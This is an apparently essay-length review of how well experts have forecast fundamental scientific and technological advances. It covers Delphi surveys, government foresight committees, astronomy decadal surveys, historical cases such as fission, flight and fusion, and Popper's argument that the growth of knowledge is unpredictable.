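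The surveys' coverage of AI rose and fell with enthusiasm in the field. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched all the Delphi survey topics for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and found 13 matching topics in the 1987 survey, 14 in 1992 and 10 in 1997. The number then fell to 5, then 1, then none in 2010. Two years later a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and helped to start the present boom. There were 6 AI topics in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025.

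A word search can miss topics that describe AI in other terms, so the zero doesn't prove that the 2010 experts ignored the subject. Still, the organisers choose topics a few years before they publish a survey, and the peaks match earlier periods of excitement about AI. The 2015 survey did better. Seven years before ChatGPT appeared, one of its topics was an AI that understands and joins in people's conversations.

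### What a second round does to the answers

Yokoo blames the mistake about cloning partly on the way Delphi surveys report results. The published date is a median, so a few respondents who expect a breakthrough much sooner have little effect on it. That is a weakness, but Yokoo does not say how many respondents had expected cloned livestock early. If none had, reporting the results differently would not have helped.

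Showing people the group's answers also brings their own answers closer together. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that a second round moved the expected date two or three years later for about 20% of topics and narrowed the range of answers for about half. The National Research Council notes researchers' concern that seeking consensus suppresses valuable information.

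*Delphi Critique* makes the stronger objection that members agree because they see where the group stands and move towards it. However, it relies on selected examples and does not systematically compare Delphi with other methods. A committee meeting in person might suppress unusual views even more than Delphi does. The organisers of the tenth Japanese survey looked at the range of opinion before it converged, hoping to find potential innovations there.

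### The UK's foresight programme

In 1994 the UK government launched its Technology Foresight Programme, which included a large Delphi survey. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, ministers wanted to tie public spending on science more closely to wealth creation and the quality of life. The experts were therefore both forecasting technologies and helping to decide what to fund.

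*Den teknologiske udviklings mulige miljøkonsekvenser*, a study for Denmark's environment agency (Miljøstyrelsen), includes Delphi statements that appear to come from the UK survey. One is a trend forecast that the real cost of telecommunications would fall by 75%. Others are milestones: homes and workplaces would get a large library of audio, video and text on demand, and aircraft carrying more than 1,000 passengers would use existing airports. People now have such a library, but no airline flies an aircraft that large.

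Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, reviewed the experts' estimates and found them too optimistic. Experts have a reason to be optimistic when their forecasts help attract money to their field. But forecasters with nothing to gain are often overconfident too, so the optimism alone doesn't prove that money was the cause.

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, thought the organisers had rushed the panels, pressing them to reach conclusions before they had fully analysed their data and leaving them too little time to work out alternative futures. It also found the division into 15 panels arbitrary. Such divisions can matter because an advance that begins in one field and transforms another may fall outside every panel's remit.

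The UK dropped the Delphi survey from its next round of foresight. The organisers still wanted to set priorities but put more emphasis on encouraging people to think ahead, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003).

### Two early committees

A committee has more freedom than a Delphi panel, because its members can explain how one development might lead to another and need not attach a date to everything. In 1937 the US National Resources Committee, a federal planning body, published *Technological Trends and National Policy*. A group led by the sociologist William Ogburn picked out 13 inventions that might soon have wide effects:

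- the mechanical cotton picker
- air conditioning
- plastics
- the photoelectric cell
- artificial fibres made from cellulose
- synthetic rubber
- prefabricated houses
- television
- facsimile transmission
- the car trailer
- petrol made from coal
- aircraft that can climb steeply
- growing crops in trays

It was a good list. American factories made synthetic rubber on a huge scale during the Second World War, and most US homes had a television by the late 1950s. But petrol from coal and crops grown in trays remained marginal in the US. Nearly all the inventions already existed in some working form, so the group was mainly forecasting how far they would spread.

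The 13 do not include radar, the jet engine, antibiotics, the electronic computer or nuclear energy, all of which were in use by the end of 1945. When the report came out in 1937, radar was a military secret. Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, but nobody had turned it into a practical drug. A better-informed committee might have included both, but it could not have consulted an expert on nuclear fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938, a year and a half after the report.

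Von Kármán's group had better access to secret work when it wrote *Toward New Horizons* in 1945. Its members had inspected captured German laboratories and interviewed the engineers. They told the Army Air Forces to prepare for aircraft faster than sound, missiles with ranges of thousands of miles, and missiles that would seek out enemy aircraft. They also expected pilots to be able to fly and find targets in any weather.

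Much of this happened quickly. Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound in 1947, the US Army deployed guided anti-aircraft missiles in 1954, and the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957. Von Kármán's group deserves credit for taking these possibilities, particularly the long-range missile, seriously when others doubted them. But Germany had already fired thousands of V-2 rockets and flown jets in combat, so the group could start from working machines.

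The group correctly forecast long-range missiles, but it could not plan for the transistor, which made them much more practical. Physicists at Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in December 1947, after the group wrote its forecast. By 1962 the US had deployed the Minuteman missile, which had a guidance computer built with transistors.

The Air Forces also acted on the advice, backing a large new centre for testing engines and aircraft that opened in Tennessee in 1951. Some of the forecasts may therefore have come true partly because von Kármán's group made them. Gordon and Helmer recognised the same difficulty with their own study, since publishing a forecast can help bring about the predicted event or provoke people into preventing it.

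### A panel of computer scientists in 1996

In 1996 the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, a US advisory body, marked its tenth anniversary with a symposium about its next ten years, and it published the proceedings as *Defining a Decade*. At one session, transcribed in *Visions for the Future of the Fields* by Clark, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1997), seven prominent computer scientists and engineers discussed the future of computing. They did not have to agree on a report, so the transcript includes individual opinions that a committee might have removed. The table compares some of their remarks with later events, mostly up to 2007.

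| | Forecast or hope in 1996 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Named | A billion people will use the Internet after 2000 (Robert Lucky) | Use reached about a billion in 2005 |
| Named | Silicon chips will keep gaining power for 20 years (Juris Hartmanis) | Broadly right, though processors stopped getting much faster at single tasks around 2005 |
| Named | Voice calls will move to the Internet's infrastructure (Lucky) | Skype opened in 2003, and telephone companies were making the change |
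| Named | All published works should go online (Raj Reddy) | Google began scanning library collections in 2004, but copyright kept many books closed |
| Named, but late | Software agents will work out how to do what a user asks (Edward Feigenbaum) | AI agents became able to do this in the 2020s |
| Named, but not reached | Theorists may solve some central problems, such as P versus NP, within ten years (Hartmanis) | P versus NP is still open |
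| Wrongly expected | The Internet is close to collapse (Robert Metcalfe) | It kept working as use grew enormously |
| Wrongly expected | A better processor than Intel's or operating system than Microsoft's will not matter (Lucky) | Apple's iPhone used neither when it appeared in 2007 |
| Wrongly expected | Intelligent systems will draw on knowledge that many people enter in machine-usable form (Feigenbaum) | The most capable systems learned from ordinary text instead |
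| Missed | | Ranking web pages by the links between them (1998) |
| Missed | | Social networks with hundreds of millions of members |
| Missed | | Renting computing power over the Internet by the hour (2006) |

Some of the classifications are debatable. Metcalfe was urging engineers to repair the Internet, and their improvements may have helped prove him wrong. Hartmanis disputed the claim that better systems would no longer matter. Another speaker at the symposium, Leonard Kleinrock, discussed "nomadic computing", so mobile computing was not entirely missing.

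The panel's most instructive omission was ranking web pages by their links. Mary Shaw, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that the Web was a "vast undifferentiated sea of bits" and asked for more systematic ways to search it. Two years later Larry Page and Sergey Brin, graduate students at Stanford University who were not on the panel, met that need by publishing a link-ranking method that made search far more useful.

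Feigenbaum's remarks about AI have a similar gap. He foresaw agents that would carry out a person's wishes, and he wanted the public to supply the agents' knowledge, as people were already supplying pages to the Web. He did not expect programs to learn directly from those pages. He had spent decades building expert systems, which depend on facts and rules that people write, and 25 years of experience had convinced him that knowledge mattered more than sophisticated reasoning.

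Shaw also pointed out that spreadsheets, word processors and the Web came to academic computer science from outside. She recalled that for years nobody in a university would listen to anyone who wanted to talk about text editors. A board made up of a field's leaders will get excellent advice on its current problems, but it may include nobody who is working on the next important idea.

The panel members knew they could foresee little. Reddy said that 40 years earlier people could tell that satellites and computers would matter, but had no idea of integrated circuits or the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. Lucky was sure about the billion Internet users but admitted that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what they would do online. He was right to separate the two claims, because he could extend the trend in user numbers, but many of the users' future activities did not yet exist.

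### Astronomy's decadal surveys

About every ten years, US astronomers appoint a committee to rank the telescopes and space missions that the government should fund. The committee consults hundreds of colleagues, so its ranking is close to an agreed plan for the whole field. John Bahcall led the survey for the 1990s, *The Decade of Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (1991). Its top recommendations included an infrared space telescope, a large infrared telescope on the ground and an array of dishes to observe millimetre waves.

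Astronomers eventually got versions of all three. NASA launched the space telescope, later named Spitzer, in 2003. The Gemini North telescope in Hawaii opened in 1999, and the array grew into ALMA, an international observatory in Chile that began scientific work in 2011. The survey did well at forecasting what astronomers would build, but less well at forecasting when.

The decade's two most surprising discoveries came from elsewhere. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found a planet around the Sun-like star 51 Pegasi, using a new instrument on a medium-sized French telescope that had been in service since the 1950s. Finding planets around other stars was already a goal in 1991, but this kind of planet was a surprise. It has about half the mass of Jupiter and orbits its star in just over four days, whereas most astronomers expected giant planets to form and stay far from their stars.

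In 1998 two teams reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They had been measuring distant exploding stars to find out how quickly gravity was slowing it down. Their observing programmes were foreseeable, since both teams had written proposals for telescope time, but the result contradicted what nearly everyone expected. It also gave astronomers a new problem, the nature of the "dark energy" behind the acceleration.

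Both discoveries, which the 1991 committee had no way to put on its list, had changed the plan by the 2010 survey. The 2010 committee's first choice for a large space mission was a telescope designed largely to study dark energy and search for planets.

### Setting priorities instead of predicting

Bahcall's committee had to choose instruments, so it would be unfair to judge its members as failed forecasters. A powerful general-purpose instrument is valuable even if nobody knows what it will find. In 2005, for example, astronomers used the Spitzer Space Telescope to detect the heat of planets around other stars, a use nobody had designed it for.

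Many organisers of foresight exercises defend them in similar terms. Cuhls (2016), writing about Japan's programme, describes foresight as an effort to shape the future more than to predict it. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* offers another standard, that a forecast is useful if it helps planners distinguish uncertainty they could reduce from uncertainty they can't avoid. By that standard, Lucky's admission of ignorance in 1996 was one of the panel's best contributions.

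The defence is less convincing when organisers use it to avoid any test. The Foundation for Science and Technology (2000), a UK discussion forum, recorded a debate about whether the country's foresight programme had been worth its cost. One reply was that it was wrong to expect to measure the outcome of "quality people doing quality work thinking about 2010". Now that 2010 has passed, people can measure it, at least for the statements that came with dates. It is harder to show that the exercise led to better decisions, because nobody knows what officials would have funded without it. Someone at the same meeting said it was easier to point to people who had made money than to prove that foresight had caused their success.

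Advising on funding also affects what a committee writes. A proposal needs a purpose, a cost and people ready to do the work. Anything that meets those conditions is already part of somebody's plans, which by definition rules out a fundamental advance. Even a committee with no interest in promoting its members' projects will therefore fill most of its report with extensions of existing programmes. That suits a funding agency, but people who read the report as a ten-year forecast will underestimate how much the field could change.

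### A forecast that never closes

The National Research Council's 2010 study proposed replacing occasional reports with a system that runs continuously. The system would collect ideas and data from many countries and from people outside the usual expert circles, and watch for early signs of surprising technologies. The study suggested that Delphi surveys could be part of the system, because organisers could repeat them at regular intervals or whenever new data arrived. It also favoured using several methods on the same question, since each has its own blind spots.

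Researchers tried parts of the idea, most closely in SciCast, a forecasting market that George Mason University ran with money from the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Thousands of people signed up to forecast developments in science and technology, and could change their estimates as news came in. The project ended in 2015 after about two years, too soon to test ten-year forecasts, and most of its questions covered much shorter periods.

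A permanent forecasting system could have corrected some of these mistakes. Japan's experts would have changed their date for cloned livestock as soon as they heard about Dolly, and a US committee could have added nuclear energy to its list early in 1939, when physicists around the world were repeating the fission experiment. Planners would then have had more than six years' warning of the atomic bomb, although they would still have had none in 1937, when they were asking about the next ten years.

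## What were experts saying shortly before major breakthroughs?

Leading experts have often doubted a breakthrough until shortly before it happened, and sometimes for months afterwards. Many of them knew the goal well but did not know about the discovery that would make it possible. Experts have also predicted some major discoveries decades ahead and promised others that never came, so their famous mistakes are a poor guide to their overall judgement.

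### Rutherford and atomic energy

Scientists discussed releasing energy from atoms for almost 40 years before anyone knew how to do it. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the debate back to the discovery of radioactivity. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy compared the Earth to a storehouse of explosives that might only need a detonator. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky was certain that people would control atomic energy, either soon or in a century. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane also expected success, but only after people had travelled to the Moon.

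In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Ernest Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory, split lithium nuclei with protons from an accelerator. Newspapers promised limitless energy. Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, replied at a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy with the means and knowledge of the day was "talking moonshine".

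He was right about accelerators. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for particles), but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. Even if each proton carried just 20,000 electronvolts, the beam would use over 100,000 times as much energy as the splits released.

Rutherford's defenders stress that he spoke only of present means and knowledge, but a 1939 biography quotes a stronger remark from the same meeting, that scientists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. He was less sure by January 1936, when he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce many of them with little energy. Three years later, physicists found that fission does this.

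Other experts were divided. Ernest Lawrence, who had invented a more powerful accelerator, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Albert Einstein compared it to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. The solution did not depend on better aim, so Lawrence's optimism was no better founded than Bohr's pessimism.

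One of the last dismissals of atomic energy appeared in a report by the National Resources Committee, which had published the 1937 list of promising inventions. In January 1939, H. C. Dickinson, a senior official at the US National Bureau of Standards, wrote in the report that atomic energy was possible but unattainable in practice. A German journal published the evidence for fission that same month.

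### Szilard's chain reaction

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. He later recalled that the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to him as he crossed a street. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, releasing four neutrons, and so on. About 80 doublings would be enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium.

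Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He had described how a bomb could work, but he didn't know which element to use. He suspected beryllium, partly because an error in the published mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. He then asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to test all the elements one by one, but Weizmann couldn't raise the money. In late December 1938, after another candidate had failed, Szilard asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He cancelled the request a month later, when he learned of fission.

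The right element was uranium, which physicists had been splitting since 1934 without realising it. That year Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and appeared to have made heavier elements. Researchers in Berlin and Paris spent the next few years trying to identify the products. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a product they had taken for radium was barium, whose nucleus is a little over half as heavy as uranium's. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had stretched and broken like a drop of liquid, releasing about 200 million electronvolts. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said they had all been fools not to see it before.

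Almost no one anticipated fission. Badash and colleagues, who conclude that no one did, explain that in decades of experiments physicists had only seen small particles come out of heavy nuclei. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack did suggest that Fermi's uranium might be breaking into several large pieces, but she did not test the idea and other researchers ignored it. By the end of that year, Noddack and Szilard between them had most of the idea behind the atomic bomb, but a panel of leading nuclear physicists would probably have included neither.

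### The doubts of 1939

Many physicists still doubted that fission would have practical uses. When Szilard proposed keeping the research secret in early 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant, and Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%.

By April, teams in Paris and New York had shown that each fission releases more than one neutron on average, which made a chain reaction plausible. The doubts then shifted to engineering. Bohr had realised that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. He told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough of it for a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". Even Szilard thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. In Britain, the government's chief scientific adviser,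 Henry Tizard, did not believe anyone could make a bomb.

In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, when earlier estimates had been in tons. The US spent about $2 billion developing atomic bombs and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. The effort was enormous, as Bohr had expected, but he was wrong to think that this ruled the bomb out.

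The discovery of fission changed, within weeks, what experts could forecast. J. Robert Oppenheimer first tried to prove to a colleague at Berkeley that fission was impossible. Hours later he saw the signals on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about power stations and bombs. From then on, physicists could argue in detail about the bomb as a milestone. In 1935, ten years before the bomb, they had the goal but no good reason to expect it in 1945 rather than 1985.

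### Flight and gene editing

Experts also misjudged powered flight by relying on a sound calculation about existing methods. In 1901 Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American astronomers, argued that a machine able to carry even one person would require a new metal or a new force. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother Orville that same year that people would not fly for 50 years.

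The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. They had built a light petrol engine, tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and learned to steer by twisting the wings. Newcomb's rule about size was correct, but it didn't show that a machine carrying one person was already too big.

Doubts about CRISPR gene editing lasted only a few months. By 2005 researchers could change a chosen gene in human cells with zinc-finger nucleases, but they had to design a new protein for each target. CRISPR, an easier method, came from research on how bacteria resist viruses, some of it at a company that made yoghurt cultures. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed that they could direct a bacterial protein to cut DNA at a chosen place. Dana Carroll, a pioneer of the zinc-finger method, wrote that year that CRISPR was worth trying but might not work on the tightly packed DNA of more complex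 cells. Several laboratories had it working in human cells by early 2013.

Carroll's caution was reasonable, as was Rutherford's about accelerators. Someone who knows a field's methods well can tell why those methods fall short, but this knowledge does little to help them foresee a new method from somewhere else.

### How astronomers find new phenomena

Individual cases can be chosen to support almost any argument, so counts are better evidence. In *Physicists and astronomy*, Harwit (1981) examined the discovery of 43 kinds of phenomena in the sky, from comets to pulsars. Most of the discoveries made between 1954 and 1979 came within five years of when the technique they required was introduced, and none came from instruments more than 25 years old. Chance often played a part, and none of the observers Harwit names had clearly anticipated what they would find.

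Theorists had seldom predicted the discoveries either. One exception was the faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe. George Gamow, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted it more than a decade before Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked it up in 1965 as unexplained noise in an antenna. The Princeton physicists who explained the noise did not know about the prediction, so it had no effect on the discovery.

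Many of the discoverers came from outside astronomy. Physicists made two-thirds of the major observational discoveries after the Second World War, although they were less than a third of the people working in astronomy. Harwit noted that the committee behind the decadal survey for the 1970s had no plan for attracting more physicists.

His list is biased because it includes only new kinds of phenomena and leaves out precise measurements of known ones, which astronomers are more likely to plan. The radio astronomer Ron Ekers made a broader count of major discoveries over about 60 years. *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (Norris, 2016) lists seven of the 17 discoveries he counted as the result of planned investigations. *The SKA Mid-frequency All-sky Continuum Survey* (2014) gives the total as 18, also with seven planned, so the share is about 40% either way.

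Norris also compared the Hubble Space Telescope's achievements with the key projects in its funding proposal. For the achievements, he used *National Geographic* magazine's list of the telescope's ten major discoveries, which he acknowledges is subjective.

| How the work began | Discoveries in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Key project in the proposal | A better measurement of how fast the universe is expanding |
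| Planned by individual scientists | Galaxies around quasars; masses of giant black holes; atmospheres of planets around other stars; planetary nebulae |
| Unplanned | The accelerating expansion of the universe; a comet's collision with Jupiter; deep images of distant galaxies; discs around young stars in Orion; galaxies where gamma-ray bursts occur |

Only one of the ten was a key project, but not all of the other nine were surprises. Norris later refers to "the 90% of discoveries that are unexpected", but his own table classes only half of the ten as unplanned. Some of the unplanned work was still deliberate. For example, astronomers chose to take the deep images after the telescope was in orbit. They could not have planned before the launch to watch the comet hit Jupiter, because nobody discovered the comet until three years later.

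The line between planned and unplanned discoveries is also uncertain. *From Cosmic Birth to Living Earths* (2015) lists the atmospheres of distant planets and the black holes at the centres of most galaxies among results that Hubble's planners could not have foreseen, but Norris counts related work as planned. Whether a result counts as planned probably depends on when the planning took place. When Hubble was launched in 1990, astronomers had not confirmed a planet around any other star, but they knew of several by the time they proposed to study such planets' atmospheres.

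*From Cosmic Birth to Living Earths* also points out that Hubble achieved its original goals. The proposal therefore accurately predicted what astronomers would do with the telescope, but was a poor guide to which results they would value most.

### Tracing innovations back to research

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers worked backwards from useful inventions to try to find out how much had come from research with a practical aim and how much from basic research done to understand nature.

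The US Defense Department's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapons systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with an earlier one and traced the improvements to specific research events, mostly within the previous 20 years. They found about 700 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, about two events, came from science with no practical aim.

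The design favoured that result because the systems were mostly upgrades and 20 years is a short time for basic research to reach a weapon. The teams also gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted no more than a minor improvement to a component. After federal science agencies raised concerns about a draft, the department replaced a sentence about the very small contribution of undirected research with a milder one.

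The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, then funded a study called TRACES (1968). It traced the origins of five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. Of about 340 key events, around 70% were research with no practical mission, 20% were mission-oriented research and 10% were development. This result was nearly as predictable as Hindsight's, because TRACES chose innovations with deep scientific roots and set no limit on how far back events could date.

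Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps (1976) studied ten major advances in treating heart and lung diseases. With the help of many specialists, they picked out 529 research articles that were key to those advances. They classed 62% of the articles as basic research, and 41% reported work that had no clinical goal at the time.

Funders often cited these figures, but *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (Smith, 1987) questioned the method. In 2003 Jonathan Grant of RAND and his colleagues tried to repeat the analysis, but they found the original method ambiguous and could not repeat it reliably (*Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous*, Times Higher Education, 2003). When they applied a different method to the care of newborn babies, they classed between 2% and 21% of the underlying research as basic.

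None of the three studies recorded what experts had expected, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting. They also started from successes, so they can't show how often similar research led to no innovation. The most relevant result is from TRACES, which found that about 90% of the research without a practical mission was complete ten years before the innovation. If that is typical, a forecaster could often have read most of the necessary science ten years ahead. The hard part would have been picking out the few relevant results among thousands of others and seeing how they fitted together.

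### Discoveries that arrived as predicted

Some major discoveries were forecast in detail. In 1964 Peter Higgs and other theorists proposed a mechanism that gives particles mass, which implied the existence of a new particle, the Higgs boson. The theory did not predict the particle's mass, but by 1977 theorists had shown that either the Higgs boson or some other new effect should appear below about a trillion electronvolts, so engineers knew roughly how powerful a collider they needed. The European laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and physicists announced the discovery in 2012.

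Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and in the 1970s astronomers found two stars spiralling together at the rate his theory implied. The US government paid for LIGO, a pair of detectors with arms four kilometres long, to detect the waves directly. The first version ran from 2002 to 2010 and found none, but an upgraded version detected them in September 2015.

In both cases, physicists knew from a well-tested theory what signal to look for, they could calculate how sensitive the instrument had to be, and governments funded the search for decades. The dates were still hard to predict. Kip Thorne, one of LIGO's founders, lost a 1981 bet that someone would detect gravitational waves before 2000.

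The fundamental advances were the theories behind these milestones. Einstein's theory of gravity gave later physicists a precise prediction to test, but in 1905, ten years before he completed it, no one could have planned a search for gravitational waves.

### Fusion and other broken promises

Controlled fusion shows that a known goal, established physics and public money are not always enough. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as happens in the Sun. Badash and colleagues report that the astronomer Arthur Eddington was already wondering in 1920 whether people would learn to use this energy. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within 20 years.

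In 1958 Cockcroft, by then head of Britain's main atomic research centre, said he was 90% certain that a machine called ZETA had achieved fusion. It had not, and the centre withdrew the claim within months. A 1976 US government plan forecast that, with maximum funding, there would be a demonstration reactor by about 1990, and a 1980 law set a target of around 2000. ITER, an international test reactor, was due to start operating in 2016, but in 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034.

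Supporters reply that the forecasts depended on money that never came. This is a fair defence of the 1976 plan, which included a lowest-funding case in which a reactor might never arrive. It does not excuse the forecasts of the 1950s, when physicists underestimated how quickly hot gas escapes from a magnetic field. They could calculate the conditions needed for fusion, but not how large a machine they would need to maintain them. Collider designers had a much better idea of what their machine could do.

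Fusion research has made progress, though. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules of electricity, so the facility was still far from working as a power station.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

People remember Rutherford's "moonshine" remark because nuclear energy arrived, while Bhabha's prediction is much less famous. A fair test of experts' judgement needs examples from all four boxes of the table.

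| | It arrived | It did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Leading experts expected it | Higgs boson, gravitational waves | Fusion power by 1975 |
| Leading experts doubted it | Nuclear energy, powered flight | Cold fusion |

In 1989 two chemists claimed to have achieved cold fusion, producing fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists were sceptical, and other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result. Sceptics get little credit for such cases because people soon forget failed ideas.

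Suppose leading physicists consider 100 unlikely ideas and give each a 10% chance, as Fermi did with the chain reaction. If they are perfectly calibrated, ten of the ideas will work. A historian who starts from the breakthroughs will find ten cases in which experts thought success unlikely, and may never hear of the other 90. The success of the chain reaction therefore doesn't prove that Fermi's 10% was a bad estimate, though he may have been wrong to resist secrecy, given what was at stake.

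Knowing the outcome also makes it seem more predictable than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Bohr's remark about being fools may partly reflect the same effect, since fission looked obvious only after Frisch explained it.

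A fair test would list the ideas experts were discussing in a given year, such as 1933, and record what they thought of each before checking which succeeded. The 1933 list would include atomic energy, with Rutherford against it and Lawrence in favour, but not fission, because even Noddack did not suggest it until 1934.

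## Is a fundamental advance unpredictable in principle?

Nobody can describe a new idea before somebody has thought of it, and in that narrow sense a fundamental advance is unpredictable. People can still forecast that advances will come, how fast, and what they might make possible. Several people often make the same discovery independently, which suggests that many discoveries come within reach at a particular time, but that time is hard to recognise ten years ahead.

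### Popper's argument

The best-known argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that social scientists can discover laws or trends that let them predict history. Marxism was a leading example. He summarised his argument in a preface, which Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes at length.

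Popper's first premise is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of the economist Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know how much more food people would learn to produce. Popper's second premise is that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history and that no theory of history can be comparable to theoretical physics.

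Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Popper found it convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He also worked out a formal proof, using a technique he credited to the mathematician Alan Turing. The proof concerns a scientist or a calculating machine that tries to predict its own future results. Popper argued that neither can finish the prediction before it has the results. He applied the same reasoning to a whole society of scientists.

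The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined someone in the Old Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and so invents the wheel. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires the concept.

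However, MacIntyre's forecaster could have said that within ten years one person would be able to move a load that then took five. That would have been a milestone forecast that left the invention unspecified. H. G. Wells made a similar forecast in 1914, when he put atomic bombs in a novel without knowing how one could work.

### What the argument leaves open

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has any of it today. This does not show that there will be much of it, or that people cannot correctly guess some of what later scientists will accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who correctly tells students that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, without showing that the exam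 contains any such questions.

This objection refutes Popper's claim to have settled the matter by logic. It helps forecasters much less because, as the article accepts, past experience gives everyone good reason to expect discoveries that nobody has anticipated.

Popper himself allowed some predictions. He thought economists, for example, could predict that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed Popper's critique in a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, *Popper vs macrohistory* (Sandberg, 2021). According to its abstract, the critique goes too far in places, and people can, in a sense, study the long-run future through falsifiable claims, which evidence could prove wrong.

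Forecasts of a rate of progress are one kind that Popper's argument allows, because they need not describe the inventions that the progress will depend on. From the late 1990s, the world's chip makers published a joint roadmap with targets for the next 15 years. They coloured a target red if nobody yet knew how to manufacture chips that would meet it. The engineers were therefore forecasting how fast chips would improve without describing the inventions they still needed to make.

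Masrani doubts that such forecasts deserve much trust. Max Daniel, also of the Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that predicting the arrival of dangerous AI is harder than predicting the climate in 2100 but not a different kind of problem. Masrani replied that climate forecasts use physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas technology forecasts extend trends, which can stop.

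The difference is real, but Masrani overstates it. The climate in 2100 also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, and therefore on inventions such as cheaper solar panels. And a forecaster can give a trend a 70% chance of continuing without any guarantee that it will. Nearly half of the quantitative trend forecasts that Mullins's team checked came true, which makes such forecasts useful for planning, though much less reliable than a law of nature.

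Popper's argument also applies only to ideas that nobody has had yet. Somebody may already have described a fundamental advance that the field has not planned for. Noddack suggested that uranium might be splitting more than four years before other scientists took the idea seriously. A forecaster in 1935 could in principle have read her paper and given it a 5% chance of being right, but would have had to find it among many other neglected suggestions, most of them wrong.

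### Discoveries that several people make

Two or more people have often had the same idea at about the same time, which would seldom happen if ideas came only from rare individual genius. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone almost simultaneously. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such cases. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), Ogburn and Thomas searched biographies, letters and notebooks covering 1420 to 1901. They found five claimed inventors of the steamboat and at least six of the electric railway, and asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

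The sociologist Robert Merton drew a similar conclusion in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He thought a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. This explanation fits multiple discovery well, because people in different places who have the same knowledge and tools and are working on the same problem will often reach the same solution.

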